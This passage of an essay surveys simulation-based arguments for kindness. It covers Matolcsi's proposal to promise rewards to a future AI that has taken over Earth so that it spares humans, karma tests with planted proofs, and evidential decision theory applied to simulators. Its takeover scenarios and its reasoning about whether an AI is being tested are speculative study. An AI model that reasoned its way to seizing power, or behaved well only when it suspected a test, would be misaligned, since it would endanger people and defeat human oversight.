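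Simulators can make an AI more confident that it is in a test by running more tests, but this does not reduce the total reward they must give. Suppose humans stay in control in one world for every 99 in which they fail, and each successful civilisation runs one test. An AI that has taken over then has a 1 in 100 chance of being in a test, so the reward for sparing Earth must exceed 99 planets. If each successful civilisation runs 1,000 tests instead, the chance is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%, and a reward of just over a tenth of a planet is enough. But the thousand rewards together still come to more than 99 planets, the number of Earths they save.

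Humans in successful worlds must therefore give up more planets than humans elsewhere get to keep. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being and would rather fill those planets with happy people. He still thinks it is worth giving up several empty planets to save one full of people, because he gives weight to the ordinary wish that his friends and their children not be killed.

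If success is rare enough, successful civilisations will have too little to offer for each failed world, however generous they are. Soares imagined that success might depend on 75 even-odds coincidences all turning out well, which would happen in only one world in about 4 × 10^22. There would then be more failed worlds for each successful civilisation than stars it could reach, so it could not offer even one star for each. Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that they should cover all civilisations roughly like ours, including those whose histories diverged from ours 200 years ago and may have left them better prepared.

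### Whether anyone would keep it

The simulators will already be safe by the time they can deliver the rewards, so they may not keep their promise. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubted that anything people do today could bind them after so great a change in their circumstances. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well honour the vow if it took only one part in a hundred million of his money. Dai answered that people who want to fill the universe with good lives would feel the loss more than a rich person feels a small expense, because each extra planet would be worth as much to them as the last.

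Matolcsi wants to make the commitment now because he expects his reasons to seem weaker once everyone he loves is safe. Another reader suggested that an AI with no idea whether humans would keep the promise would put the chance at one half, and would still want to accept the deal. The expected reward in a test then falls from 10 planets to 5, and the break-even credence rises from 1/11 to 1/6, or about 17%. A larger reward could make up for that much doubt, but it would not help if people kept only to the letter of the promise. Nelson warned that they might fulfill a vague promise in some trivial and convenient way.

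### Rival offers

An AI that wins can run simulations too. A reader of Matolcsi's post suggested that it might create vast numbers of copies of its younger self, so that any young AI would expect to be one of the copies and could safely ignore humans. If AIs win far more often than humans do, they can run far more simulations than humans can.

Extra copies alone would not change the decision of an AI that cares only about real planets. Suppose that for each AI that really takes over a world, there are 10 copies in human-run tests and 1,000 in simulations whose owners reward nothing. If they all spare humans, the original loses 1 planet, the copies in tests gain 100 between them, and the other 1,000 are unaffected. To make refusing the better choice, the victorious AIs would have to give more than 99 planets in total to copies that refuse to spare humans. No AI that values every planet equally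 would give up that many to keep one.

Simulators with other aims might still reward different behaviour. Nelson listed this as a way his proposal could fail, since an AI that took all such offers seriously could become impossible to predict. Matolcsi doubts that many other simulators are as probable as a successful human civilisation. His view is more plausible for an AI that has just defeated humans than for a civilisation wondering about its own unknown simulators.

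### Karma tests

Matolcsi's promise fails if the AI becomes certain that no humans anywhere stayed in control, since nobody would be left to reward it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, tries to solve this problem by proposing simulations of worlds in which logic itself seems different. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit what the inhabitants think and observe so that false reasoning always appears to work.

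In one example, a group of old ladies who have mastered wizardry rule a fantasy world. Whenever they try to reason about the universe from first principles, the simulators adjust their thoughts so that magic seems mathematically inevitable. After a few years, the simulators take them out of the simulation and tell them that magic doesn't exist. Rulers who showed mercy receive resources in the real world, while cruel ones become ordinary citizens with no reward. Because the simulators might be in a test themselves, they do not punish the cruel harshly.

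An AI that seemed to have proved that AIs always defeat their makers would then have to consider that simulators might have planted the proof. The author admits that this possibility is remote but thinks it might persuade an AI to use a billionth of the universe to be kind to humans. With about 10^22 stars in reach, a billionth would be ten trillion stars. If the reward were as large as everything the AI already controls, a one-in-a-billion chance of receiving it would justify giving up that share.

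The author also believes that altered logic makes the bargain more attractive to updateless agents. An updateless AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will give up a planet only if it gets more than a planet's worth of paperclips elsewhere. Someone who values happy people in the same way loses by that exchange, so the two sides are in a zero-sum game. But if neither side knows whether AI is easy or hard to control, they can insure each other. Humans give up some planets if control turns out to be easy, AIs do so if it turns out to be hard, and both end up with something either way. This still doesn't increase the total number of planets, so it helps only those who would accept a smaller expected total to avoid losing everything.

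A critic replied that odd human behaviour is weak evidence about what happens elsewhere, particularly if the humans are trying to fool an AI. The critic added that a civilisation that had no trouble with AI would have no reason to run such tests. The author answered that any group that feared total defeat by any sort of enemy might have a similar motive.

### Whose wishes to serve

Matolcsi's proposal is more specific than the karma tests, which reward kindness to weaker agents in general. He published a rough list of rewards, so an AI that read it would have a fair idea of what to do. He would give the AI 10 planets for leaving humans alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover, and 2 planets for permanently leaving at least some people alive and free.

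In a comment on the karma tests, Matolcsi asked how an agent that doubted even logic could know whom it was supposed to be kind to. Its simulators might care about humans or octopuses, or they might be crystal people who don't want anyone to break rocks. They might want the agent to create new beings as well as protect existing ones.

The author's answer was to be kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi agreed about humans and mosquitoes, but said there might not be enough room if "agent" and "existing" have no fixed meaning. The author also thought that evolution would rarely produce beings who want others to suffer. Matolcsi pointed out that beings from a world with different logic need not have evolved at all, and he saw a decent chance that trade with them "basically won't work at all". He would bargain first with possible worlds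 that split from ours after the release of ChatGPT, where humans and AIs can roughly guess what the other side wants, and only later with stranger ones.

People deciding how to treat simulated minds haven't been told what their own simulators would reward. If we live in one of the tests Matolcsi describes, the simulators are testing a future AI and may expect nothing from us. His best guess is that if we have simulators, they would want us to follow ordinary morality, including the Golden Rule. He also suggests being especially kind to young AIs, because their descendants might be our simulators and might care about their younger relatives.

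### Suffering inside the tests

A realistic test of whether a ruler will spare the weak needs people for the ruler to threaten, and some of them may be harmed. Matolcsi wants everyone in his simulations to end up glad to have been created. He would prefer the humans and animals in them to have no experiences, or to be played by willing actors from outside. If the AI being tested could detect this, he would simulate people who do have experiences and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* likewise proposes replacing anyone the rulers decide to torture with an actor and moving the intended victim out of the simulation.

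The AI itself is harder to protect. If simulators refused to put conscious AIs in tests, a conscious AI would know it wasn't being tested and could do as it liked. Matolcsi therefore accepts that some of the AIs he tests may have experiences. He would not create one so miserable that it could never be glad to exist, even though such an AI could then infer that it wasn't in one of his simulations.

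Humans can reason about their own position in the same way. Each of us knows that we are conscious, so we have some evidence that we are not in the kind of test Matolcsi would prefer to run. The AI can't verify our consciousness from outside.

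## Whether simulators are similar enough for our choices to be evidence

The evidential version of the argument works only if learning that we are kind should make us more confident that our simulators are kind too. In the earlier example, we had a 30% chance of being simulated, our lives were 1,000 better under kind simulators, and being kind made our lives 5 worse. To be worthwhile, our kindness had to raise our estimate of the probability that our simulators are kind by about 1.7 percentage points.

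Paul Almond noticed that the size of this effect depends on what else we know. In a universe like Star Trek's, we could watch dozens of alien civilisations, and our own behaviour would add little to that evidence. If we know of no aliens, our own behaviour may be the best evidence we have of how other civilisations behave.

### How much one choice reveals

We can use a simple model to calculate how much our choice affects the probability we assign to another civilisation being kind. An unknown share of all civilisations is kind to the minds they simulate, and we start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If we have watched n other civilisations decide and k of them were kind, the probability that the next one is kind is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. Our own decision adds one more observation, so the probability becomes (k + 2)/(n + 3)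 if we are kind and (k + 1)/(n + 3) if we are not. The difference is 1/(n + 3), whatever k is.

If we know of no other civilisations, our probability that our simulators are kind starts at one half, then rises to two thirds if we are kind or falls to one third if we are not, a difference of a third. If we have already seen 97 other civilisations, 90 of them kind, the probability ends up at 92% if we are kind and 91% if we are not.

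| Other civilisations observed | Difference our choice makes | Gain from kindness in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 points | 95 |
| 7 | 10 points | 25 |
| 57 | 1.7 points | 0 |
| 97 | 1 point | −2 |

The top row, which describes our situation, gives an encouraging figure of a third only because it treats every share as equally likely. A firm opinion about the share works like past observations. Someone who has studied how the strong usually treat the weak, and feels as sure of the share as if she had watched 100 civilisations, should let her own choice move her estimate by only 1/103, or about one percentage point. By contrast, if she thought that nearly all civilisations would reason their way to the same answer, but didn't know which, she should let her choice move it by almost 100 percentage points.

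Oesterheld refines a phrase of Almond's to "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He imagines that you are about to post a card saying "cooperate" in a game like Hofstadter's. A postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice is now very little evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. The postal worker gives all the players such predictions, which is why so many of them defect.

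Simulators may be in the position of these players. Suppose ours have run 997 simulated civilisations and watched how each one treated the minds it simulated. Their own choice would then shift their estimate of their own simulators by one part in a thousand, which is worth 0.3 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.3 to them, against a sacrifice of 5. Even if they fully accepted the evidential argument, they would have no reason to act on it. Our decision, made without that information, would be weak evidence about theirs. They might distrust their sample, though, since they designed the civilisations in it. The problem is smaller if they decided how to treat simulated minds before running any, and kept to that decision.

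### Minds unlike ours

The formula also assumes that our simulators come from the same pool as we do, and that nothing we know sets us apart from them. This pool, or reference class, is hard to choose. If it contains everyone who has ever had power over someone weaker, our simulators certainly belong to it, but so do all the farmers, parents and empires whose behaviour we have already observed, so n is very large. If it contains only civilisations that run conscious simulations for reasons like ours, n is zero, but our simulators may not belong to it.

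Let r be the chance that they do belong to this narrow class, and suppose that our choice tells us nothing about simulators outside it. The difference our choice makes then falls from 1/3 to r/3. With the same numbers as before, kindness gains 5 if r is 10%, and only breaks even if r is 5%. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, allows for such variation by giving each civilisation its own measure of how strongly our decision is linked to it. (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", a common name for the cooperation with distant civilisations that Oesterheld proposed.)

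The 2025 LessWrong post *Our Reality* describes simulators well outside the narrow class. It proposes that our world is run by a "paperclip maximiser", a stock example of an AI with one arbitrary goal, which need not involve paperclips. This AI expects to meet rival AIs as it spreads through space, so it simulates many biological species up to the moment when they build an AI, to learn what sort of rivals to expect. The post argues that we are more likely to be in a simulation run by a simulator that runs many, and this AI could draw on the resources of thousands of galaxies. It would be indifferent to the suffering of the people in its simulations.

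The post lists several reasons why its scenario might be wrong. Superintelligent AIs may be able to predict one another without simulating anybody's history, and an efficient simulation might have no conscious inhabitants. One reader pointed out that engineers don't simulate an aeroplane molecule by molecule, and that the AI could learn what it wanted from far cruder models. Another said that an AI that shared its makers' values would be just as curious about its rivals. This last objection helps the argument for kindness, because it means the simulators might have something like human values after all. But the scenario doesn't have to be probable to weaken the argument. If such AIs run nine out of ten worlds like ours, r is at most 10%.

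A mind very unlike ours might still decide this one question as we do. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* treats the link between agents' choices as a property of particular decisions, not of whole agents, though it says the link probably weakens as the agents differ in more important ways. A paperclip maximiser that suspected it was simulated could work through the same argument for kindness. But it would want paperclips from its own simulators, and if it cared only about paperclips at the base level, no treatment it received inside a simulation would be worth a sacrifice.

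In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* similarly argues that whatever links two agents' decisions is probably not independent of whatever gave them their values. Both object to cooperation between distant civilisations, which aims to benefit people with different values. The argument for kindness can survive this objection, since we would be glad to have simulators who share our values, but r then becomes roughly the probability that our simulators share them.

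The possibility that simulators already know all our actions is a less serious difficulty. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* suggests that distant superintelligences might have this knowledge, in which case their own actions couldn't give them evidence about ours. Simulators may well know that much about us, but they need nothing from us, and it is their own simulators' behaviour that they have to guess.

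### Who runs the simulations

Even if simulators and simulated people had similar minds, the civilisations that run most of the simulations might be unusual, and our simulators are probably among them. Suppose that unkind civilisations run 100 worlds for every one that a kind civilisation runs, because they care less about what happens inside. If a third of civilisations are kind, only 1 simulated world in 201 has kind simulators. If two thirds are kind, 2 in 102 do. Learning that kindness is twice as common as we thought would raise our chance of having kind simulators only from 0.5% to 2%, a difference of 1.5 points, which is already too small to justify a sacrifice of 5.

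Kind civilisations might instead run the most simulations, perhaps because they want as many happy lives as possible. With the ratio reversed, our own kindness would still raise the chance that our simulators are kind by only 1.5 points, from 98% to 99.5%. One civilisation's choice is informative about its simulators only if neither group runs nearly all the simulations.

A firm, a laboratory or a hobbyist might run the simulations in our world, and our simulators might be one of these too, so it is also misleading to speak of a civilisation's choice. The first firm to face the question has no other firms to observe, but a firm that enters the business after watching 997 competitors learns almost nothing about simulators from its own behaviour, even though humanity has never met another civilisation. A law that bound everyone would be closer to a single decision, but people would support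 it for different reasons, so it would be hard to say which simulators it was evidence about.

### Kindness for the sake of a reward

The reason for an act affects what it is evidence of. Oesterheld gives the example of Anna, who bandages her injured arm. She knows she did it to stop the bleeding, so she doesn't conclude that people in general like to bandage things. He writes that if you do something only for a certain reason, your act is no evidence about people who don't know or care about that reason.

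If a firm treats its simulated minds well only because it hopes to have kind simulators, its kindness is evidence about simulators who would act on the same calculation, but not about those who act from sympathy or have never thought about the matter. If one simulator in ten would decide by this argument, the difference falls from 33 percentage points to 3.3, which is still enough to justify the sacrifice in the example. But the argument is obscure, and one in ten seems too high. When Oesterheld considers superrational cooperation across the universe, he is willing to assume that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us. But he can count on vast numbers of civilisations, while we have at most one set of simulators. If there is only a 0.01% chance that our simulators would decide by this argument, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.0001/3 × 1,000 = 0.01, which is far less than the sacrifice of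 5.

Calculated kindness doesn't show that a civilisation is compassionate, because the calculation already explains the kindness. Oesterheld compares a similar inference to seeing a wet lawn after learning that the sprinkler was on. The lawn would be wet even without rain, so its wetness no longer suggests rain.

A civilisation also cannot rely on the argument while exempting itself from being kind. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would do best if everyone else cooperated and he alone did not. Dennis considers the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the other players have no reason to follow a rule that favours him, and each could write a version with her own name in it. A firm that decides simulators in general should be kind, but that its own budget is too tight this year, should expect that its simulators also found a reason to exempt themselves.

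### When we already know our motives

Kindness that comes from compassion avoids this problem. It might be evidence that compassion is common among civilisations, and therefore that our simulators have some too. But, as noted earlier, the kind act adds little evidence if we already know how compassionate we are.

The usual illustration is the smoking lesion, the earlier case of harmless smoking. In Andy Egan's version, which *ECL potential objections and FAQ* quotes, Susan is deciding whether to smoke, and a single condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Most people agree that she should smoke, but evidential decision theory seems to forbid it.

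Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed have defended the theory by considering how the condition would lead Susan to smoke, presumably by making her want to. Suppose that 80% of people who want to smoke have the condition, and that among these people, those who smoke have it just as often as those who resist. Once Susan notices the desire, she should be 80% confident that she has the condition, whether or not she smokes. The desire "screens off" the act, meaning that once she knows about the desire, the act is no further evidence of the condition. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the tickle of desire. Ahmed stresses that evidential decision theory depends on how confident she should be given everything she knows, not on how often smokers in general get cancer.

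*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* bases the same advice on the reason for her choice. Not smoking because you can't stand tobacco is good news, but giving up smoking you enjoy to avoid cancer is "neutral news", because people who stop for that reason fare as badly as lifelong smokers. Calculated kindness can still be evidence about some simulators because, unlike the lesion, they may have weighed the same argument as we have.

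Screening off can shrink the evidence from compassion to almost nothing. Suppose our simulators have a 60% chance of being kind if we are a compassionate civilisation and a 20% chance if we are not. If we have no idea which we are, acting kindly might make us 90% confident that we are compassionate, while acting unkindly would leave us at 10%. The chance that our simulators are kind would then be 56% if we act kindly and 24% if we act unkindly, a difference of 32 percentage points. But if we already know ourselves well, our confidence might be 99% after acting kindly and 96% after acting unkindly. The difference would then be only 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points, and kindness would no longer be worth 5.

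The defence that lets Susan smoke could also remove evidential theorists' reason to be kind. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* studies models of how a rational person deliberates about Newcomb's problem. If examining her own beliefs and desires can stop her act from being evidence about the hidden state of the world, evidential decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory there too. Huttegger argues that some forms of rational deliberation allow this, though he calls his proposal modest. If people deciding how to treat simulated minds could do the same, the evidential version of the argument would fail.

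An evidential theorist can reply that knowing what you want doesn't always tell you what you will conclude. Hofstadter's two schoolchildren both know they want the right answer to their division problem, but they still have to work it out. Likewise, a firm's directors may know they are compassionate and dislike losing money, without knowing which will matter more when they have to pay the electricity bill. The tickle defence works only for influences that people can notice in themselves, and people are unaware of much of what influences their hard decisions.

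This reply seems right for hard decisions but unhelpful for easy ones. People who already know they will be kind to simulated minds learn nothing about their simulators by doing so. The evidential reason to be kind is therefore strongest for people who are torn and weakest for those who would be kind anyway.

### Could kindness be bad news?

In the cases considered so far, our kindness is at worst weak evidence that our simulators are kind. The argument would be weaker still if our kindness were evidence against this.

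Oesterheld finds negative correlations between distant civilisations implausible. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would raise your estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. A few agents might reason as you do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them. Negative correlations are also limited mathematically, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Among 101 civilisations that are each as likely to be kind as not, the average correlation between two of them can't be lower than −0.01, but it can be as high as 1.

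But the limit applies to the average pair, and the argument for kindness concerns one particular pair, a civilisation and its simulators. In a long chain of simulations whose levels alternate between kind and unkind, a civilisation's kindness would be a sure sign that its simulators are unkind, even though the average correlation across all pairs, most of which aren't neighbours, would be close to zero. This could happen if people who live under harsh simulators learn to pity the weak, while people with easy lives grow careless. Both this explanation and the opposite assumption, that kind simulators produce kind people, are guesses.

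A more likely problem, raised earlier, is that kind civilisations may refuse to simulate worlds like ours. This alone doesn't reverse the effect. If nine in ten kind civilisations refuse and all the others, kind or not, run the same number of worlds each, the share of simulated worlds with kind simulators is about 5% when a third of civilisations are kind and 17% when two thirds are. More kindness is still good news for simulated people, although fewer of them have kind simulators than if no kind civilisation refused.

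The effect can reverse if we express our kindness by refusing to run simulations. Suppose that of every 100 civilisations, 50 run simulations and treat the inhabitants badly, 40 run them and treat the inhabitants well, and 10 refuse on moral grounds. Kind simulators then run 40 of every 90 simulated worlds, or 44%. If moral objections were more common, so that only 10 ran kind simulations and 40 refused, kind simulators would run 10 of every 60, or 17%. Suppose we initially think these two situations equally likely. If refusing makes us 70% confident of the second, our estimate that any simulators we have are kind falls from 31% to 25%. If running kind simulations makes us 70% confident of the first, it rises to 36%. A civilisation that wants evidence that its simulators are kind would therefore have to create minds and treat them well, even if it believes that creating them is wrong.

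### When the premise holds

For our kindness to be good evidence that our simulators are kind, they must have decided how to treat simulated minds for reasons like ours, without already knowing what many other civilisations had decided. We must also be unable to predict our own decision from what we already know about ourselves. And if kind civilisations run nearly all the simulations, or unkind ones do, our choice would hardly change the odds that our simulators are kind.

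We can roughly estimate the difference by multiplying the third that applies when we know of no other civilisations by the chance that our simulators decided for reasons like ours. If we could already half predict our own choice, we halve the result. If the chance is 20%, the difference is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 3.3 percentage points, and kindness has a net gain of 5 in the example. At 10%, kindness breaks even. At 1%, a civilisation should give up no more than 0.5 for the sake of this evidence, a tenth of what the example requires.

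## What the suffering in our world says about any simulators

If we have simulators, how they have treated us all our lives is evidence of what they are like, but the estimates so far rely almost entirely on our own choice. Our world includes tooth decay, famine and children dying of cancer, and Bostrom wrote in 2003 that ordinary empirical study of our world is the best guide to how its makers chose to set it up.

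### Cruel, careless or helpless makers

In his book *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that life in a large, stable simulation could be roughly as good as life outside one. In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) disagrees, partly because of what such a simulation would imply about its makers. He uses a kind of natural theology, inferring what a creator is like from the creation. If our world has makers, they either can't prevent its apparently pointless suffering or prefer not to.

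He thinks the first is unlikely, because anyone who can build a world can probably adjust it. For example, nobody would have thought it a miracle if Hitler had died of a heart attack. Bostrom points out in his FAQ that simulators would not be strictly omnipotent. But the argument for kindness fails if they are helpless, because they couldn't treat us any better however much they sympathised with us.

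That leaves creators who could help but don't. Schwitzgebel imagines a scientist who sees us as lab animals, an artist whose audience pays to be horrified, and an angry adolescent who enjoys our little guns and costumes. He concludes that if we have creators, they seem to be "cruel or at best grossly irresponsible".

In his reply, *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) says that this is the problem of evil, extended from God to creators in general. The familiar defences are about as convincing for other creators as they are for God. One is that our world might contain enough good to outweigh the bad, which would make creating it better than not creating it. Chalmers also doubts that an imperfect creator would make things much worse for us than we already know them to be. But he suspects that any creator we have is "at best morally imperfect", which concedes much of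 what a critic of the argument for kindness needs.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. They argue that most benevolent AIs would refuse to recreate a past full of suffering, so the simulators who run worlds like ours are mostly cruel or indifferent. *Our Reality* uses the same point to support its theory that a paperclip maximiser is running our world.

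Some philosophers of religion even welcome the idea of bad simulators. Dainton's *Natural Evil* and Crummett's *The real advantages of the simulation solution* consider whether the people who made our simulation, rather than God, might be to blame for earthquakes and diseases. This defence of God works only if our simulators have wronged us.

### How much the suffering changes the estimate

Suppose we start by putting the chance that any simulators we have are kind at 50%. Suppose also that a world as harsh as ours has a probability of 5% under kind simulators and 80% under indifferent ones. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. Our world is then 16 times as likely under indifferent simulators, and the chance that ours are kind falls to

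0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.025/0.425, or about 6%

Suppose that being kind would raise the starting estimate to 60%, while being unkind would leave it at 50%. If we are kind, the final estimate is 0.03/0.35, or about 9%. Taking the suffering into account reduces the difference from 10 percentage points to less than 3.

In the earlier example, where kindness meant giving up 5, a difference of 10 points led to a gain of 25. With the smaller difference, the gain is only about 3. Even that is too high, because the 1,000 by which kind simulators improved our lives has to exclude any benefits they would already have given us, such as teeth that don't rot. If such benefits make up half of the 1,000, kindness leads to a net loss of about 1.

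The suffering in our world also weakens the causal version of the argument. In the first example of that version, kindness was worthwhile only if more than 20% of simulators rewarded it. If only kind simulators would reward it, the share who would is now about 6%.

Suffering, however, doesn't always make our choice less informative. Suppose an optimist is 90% confident that any simulators would be kind, and would be 95% confident if we were kind ourselves. Taking the suffering into account lowers these estimates to 36% and 54%, so the difference between them grows from 5 points to 18. With these likelihoods, the difference grows for anyone whose estimates both start above 80%. But such an optimist has a stronger reason to doubt that she has simulators at all.

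### Perhaps nobody is simulating us

In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) argues that the suffering in our world makes it less likely that we live in a simulation. Only a highly cooperative civilisation could build one, he says, and cooperative species develop concern for their partners. Among humans, this concern has gradually widened from family and tribe to strangers and animals. He expects simulators to have extended it to simulated minds, and so not to have created a world with as much suffering as ours.

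His evidence for this trend comes mainly from one species, humans, who still farm the animals they have begun to care about. But his reasoning is sound within its limits. The more confident we are that simulators would be kind, the more strongly the harshness of our world suggests that we have none.

To include this in the example, which starts with a 30% chance that we live in a simulation, suppose a harsh world is as likely at the base level as under indifferent simulators (80%), because nature is just as indifferent. Suppose too that the quality of life is the same in both. In each cell below, the first figure applies if we are unkind and the second if we are kind.

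| | Starting at 50% or 60% | Starting at 90% or 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any simulators we have are kind | 6% or 9% | 36% or 54% |
| Chance that we live in a simulation | 19% or 16% | 6% or 4% |
| Chance that we live in a kind simulation | 1.1% or 1.4% | 2.3% or 2.4% |

Being kind raises the chance that we live in a kind simulation by only about 0.26 percentage points in the first column and 0.17 in the second. These increases are worth 2.6 and 1.7, so neither justifies giving up 5.

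Turchin and colleagues suggest that if benevolent AIs abstain from simulating worlds like ours, the chance that we live in a simulation might fall only from 99.999% to 99.9%. These figures assume that the number of simulated worlds for each real one would drop from about 100,000 to 1,000. But indifferent or cruel simulators would run nearly all of the remaining simulations, so the people in them could expect little kindness.

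A closer resemblance between us and our simulators wouldn't help the argument. Suppose they are certain to choose as we do, and that kind simulators always make pleasant worlds. If we are kind, any simulators we have must also be kind and would have made our world pleasant. Since it isn't, we would have to conclude that we live at the base level, with no simulators to reward our kindness.

### The missing pleasant simulations

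Turchin and colleagues also describe a benevolent AI that would run enough pleasant simulations to ensure that most observers who ever exist are happy, partly to protect against hostile AIs that create suffering. They call the plan's feasibility questionable. If it had succeeded, we should expect to find ourselves in one of the pleasant simulations.

Suppose one kind of universe contains a harsh unsimulated world, 10 harsh simulations and 1,000 pleasant ones, so 11 of its 1,011 worlds are harsh, or about 1%. Another kind has the same 11 harsh worlds and no pleasant ones. If we start with even odds between the two kinds and give no extra weight to universes with more observers, finding ourselves in a harsh world leaves about a 1% chance that the pleasant simulations exist.

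The self-indication assumption removes this objection. It favours the first universe because that universe contains more observers, and this exactly cancels the evidence against it, so the odds stay even. But the pleasant simulations would not benefit us, because in either universe 10 of the 11 worlds like ours are harsh simulations.

### Compensation after death

Our simulators might be planning to treat us well later. Bostrom and Chalmers both mention an afterlife as a possibility, and Turchin and colleagues include simulations that provide one on moral grounds. If kind simulators often make up for a hard world afterwards, the suffering in ours is weaker evidence against them.

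Suppose this raises the probability of a harsh world under kind simulators from 5% to 40%. The chance that our simulators are kind is then 33% if we are unkind and 43% if we are kind, so nearly all of the original 10-point difference remains. The benefit also lies in the future, where we haven't yet observed it, so we can count the full 1,000. Even after allowing for the chance that nobody is simulating us, kindness is worth about 18, well above the 5 it requires.

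This reply can therefore save the argument only if we are fairly confident that kind simulators work this way. If we are 10% confident, and otherwise keep the original 5%, the probability of a harsh world under kind simulators is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 8.5%. Kindness is then worth about 4.4, which is again too little.

It is hard to be confident in this reply because, as critics of the afterlife proposal pointed out, simulators who can provide a pleasant afterlife could let people start there. The reply also requires an odd kind of kindness from us. Sparing our simulated minds pain would be evidence of simulators who spare people pain, which ours evidently don't. To get evidence of simulators who compensate people later, we would have to give simulated minds hard lives and then compensate them.

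### A hard life as the price of being a particular person

One possible reason for a hard beginning is that hardship makes us who we are. Schwitzgebel discusses the philosopher Eleonore Stump's related view that God may allow each person only the suffering that gives them the best chance to flourish. He objects that this would have to hold for every child who starves to death. Following David Hume, he grants that someone already certain of a good creator might accept such an explanation, but says nobody would reach it just by looking at the world.

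A different version appeals to identity. If our simulators had made a gentler world, other people would have lived in it and we would never have existed. That may give us reason to be glad they didn't, but it doesn't explain why kind simulators, with nobody particular in mind, would create us instead of happier people.

Simulators would have a reason to include suffering if they wanted to bring back particular people who have died. Turchin and colleagues describe a future AI that recreates the dead by simulating their whole world from surviving records. The simulation has to mirror each person's life, including its hardships, until the end, when the person wakes up somewhere better.

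This version combines well with compensation, but it also assumes that we are recreations of people who lived before, that the surviving records are good enough to recreate them, and that a person can't be recreated without living through everything again. If a kind simulator could assemble a finished mind directly from the records, it would do that instead. Our own kindness would be the right sort of evidence only if we were willing to make our own dead live their lives again.

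### Suffering that never happened

In 2003 Bostrom mentioned a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil. Simulators could skip parts of our lives and give us false memories of them, so perhaps all the suffering we remember is an illusion. He added that you can take this seriously only while you aren't suffering. Facal doubts that you can even then, because dwelling on a painful memory can hurt. He also sees no reason for simulators to give us such memories.

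Turchin and colleagues suggest a more modest version. A benevolent AI might let people feel ordinary pain but switch off their experience whenever the pain became too intense, leaving them with vague false memories of it. Kind simulators could then run a world that looked like ours.

But people in agony scream, plead and answer their doctors' questions. The simulators would need a process that did all this convincingly without feeling anything, and Bostrom says it isn't obvious that this is possible. Creating the memories may be difficult too. Chalmers argues, in a different context, that the obvious way to give someone detailed false memories of people and places is to simulate those people and places. By the same reasoning, the obvious way to produce a convincing memory of a month's illness is to simulate the month, including the pain.

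Even if these problems could be solved, anyone in agony would know that the theory was false in their own case. Everyone else would have to believe that the person screaming in front of them felt nothing. Defending our simulators' character in this way also removes much of our reason to be kind. Someone who really believed the theory would have little reason to call a doctor, and could just as easily dismiss the pain of the minds they simulated.

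### Judging the policy before seeing the world

Updateless reasoning is another way to avoid this problem. Before anyone knew whether their world was harsh, being kind made a difference of 10 percentage points and had a gain of 25. An updateless reasoner would choose kindness then and stick to it after learning how harsh the world is.

A policy of kindness to simulated minds would defeat itself if it exempted people in harsh worlds. The base level is probably harsh, because nobody designed it for comfort. If the people there exempted themselves, they would run harsh simulations, whose inhabitants would exempt themselves in turn, and so on down the chain.

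That is a good reason to want such people to be kind, but it gives them little hope of better treatment. The policy mostly benefits people in pleasant worlds. People in harsh worlds give up 5, and the chance that any simulators they have are kind is still only about 9%. They are in nearly the same position as a civilisation that has learned it is at the base level. They can justify the sacrifice only by setting aside their best evidence about how their simulators treat them.

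## What the argument would recommend, and whether small chances justify it

Someone who accepted the argument would still have to decide how to use the power to simulate minds. She could run no simulations of minds, or only ones whose inhabitants have good lives. She could simulate realistic lives, with the usual hardships, and compensate the inhabitants afterwards. Or she could run whatever simulations are useful to her, without regard for the inhabitants.

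Disregarding the simulated minds' welfare requires no sacrifice from the simulator. Giving them good lives makes her simulations somewhat less accurate. Compensating them with afterlives preserves the accuracy but uses computing power. Abstaining from simulation gives up everything that simulations could teach, and perhaps much more. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that on many views that value good new lives, failing to create very happy digital minds would be an immense loss. Someone who thinks we have duties only to people who already exist would see no such loss.

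### What each policy would be evidence of

Suppose civilisations at the base level divide among these four policies, and each civilisation that runs simulations simulates one world. Deeper levels would complicate the sums. At first we expect a quarter of these civilisations to follow each policy. Once we choose a policy, whichever it is, we raise our estimate of its share to 40% and lower the other three to 20% each.

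If we choose good lives, we should expect 80 of every 100 civilisations to run a simulated world, and 40 of those worlds to be pleasant. With the 100 base worlds, that makes 180, so the chance that we live in a simulation is 80/180, or 44.4%. But our world is hard, which rules out the 40 pleasant ones. Of the 140 that remain, 20 lead to compensation.

| Policy we choose | We are simulated, before we consider what our world is like | We are in a pleasant simulation, before we consider it | Compensation awaits us, given that our world is hard |
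|---|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 37.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Good lives only | 44.4% | 22.2% | 14.3% |
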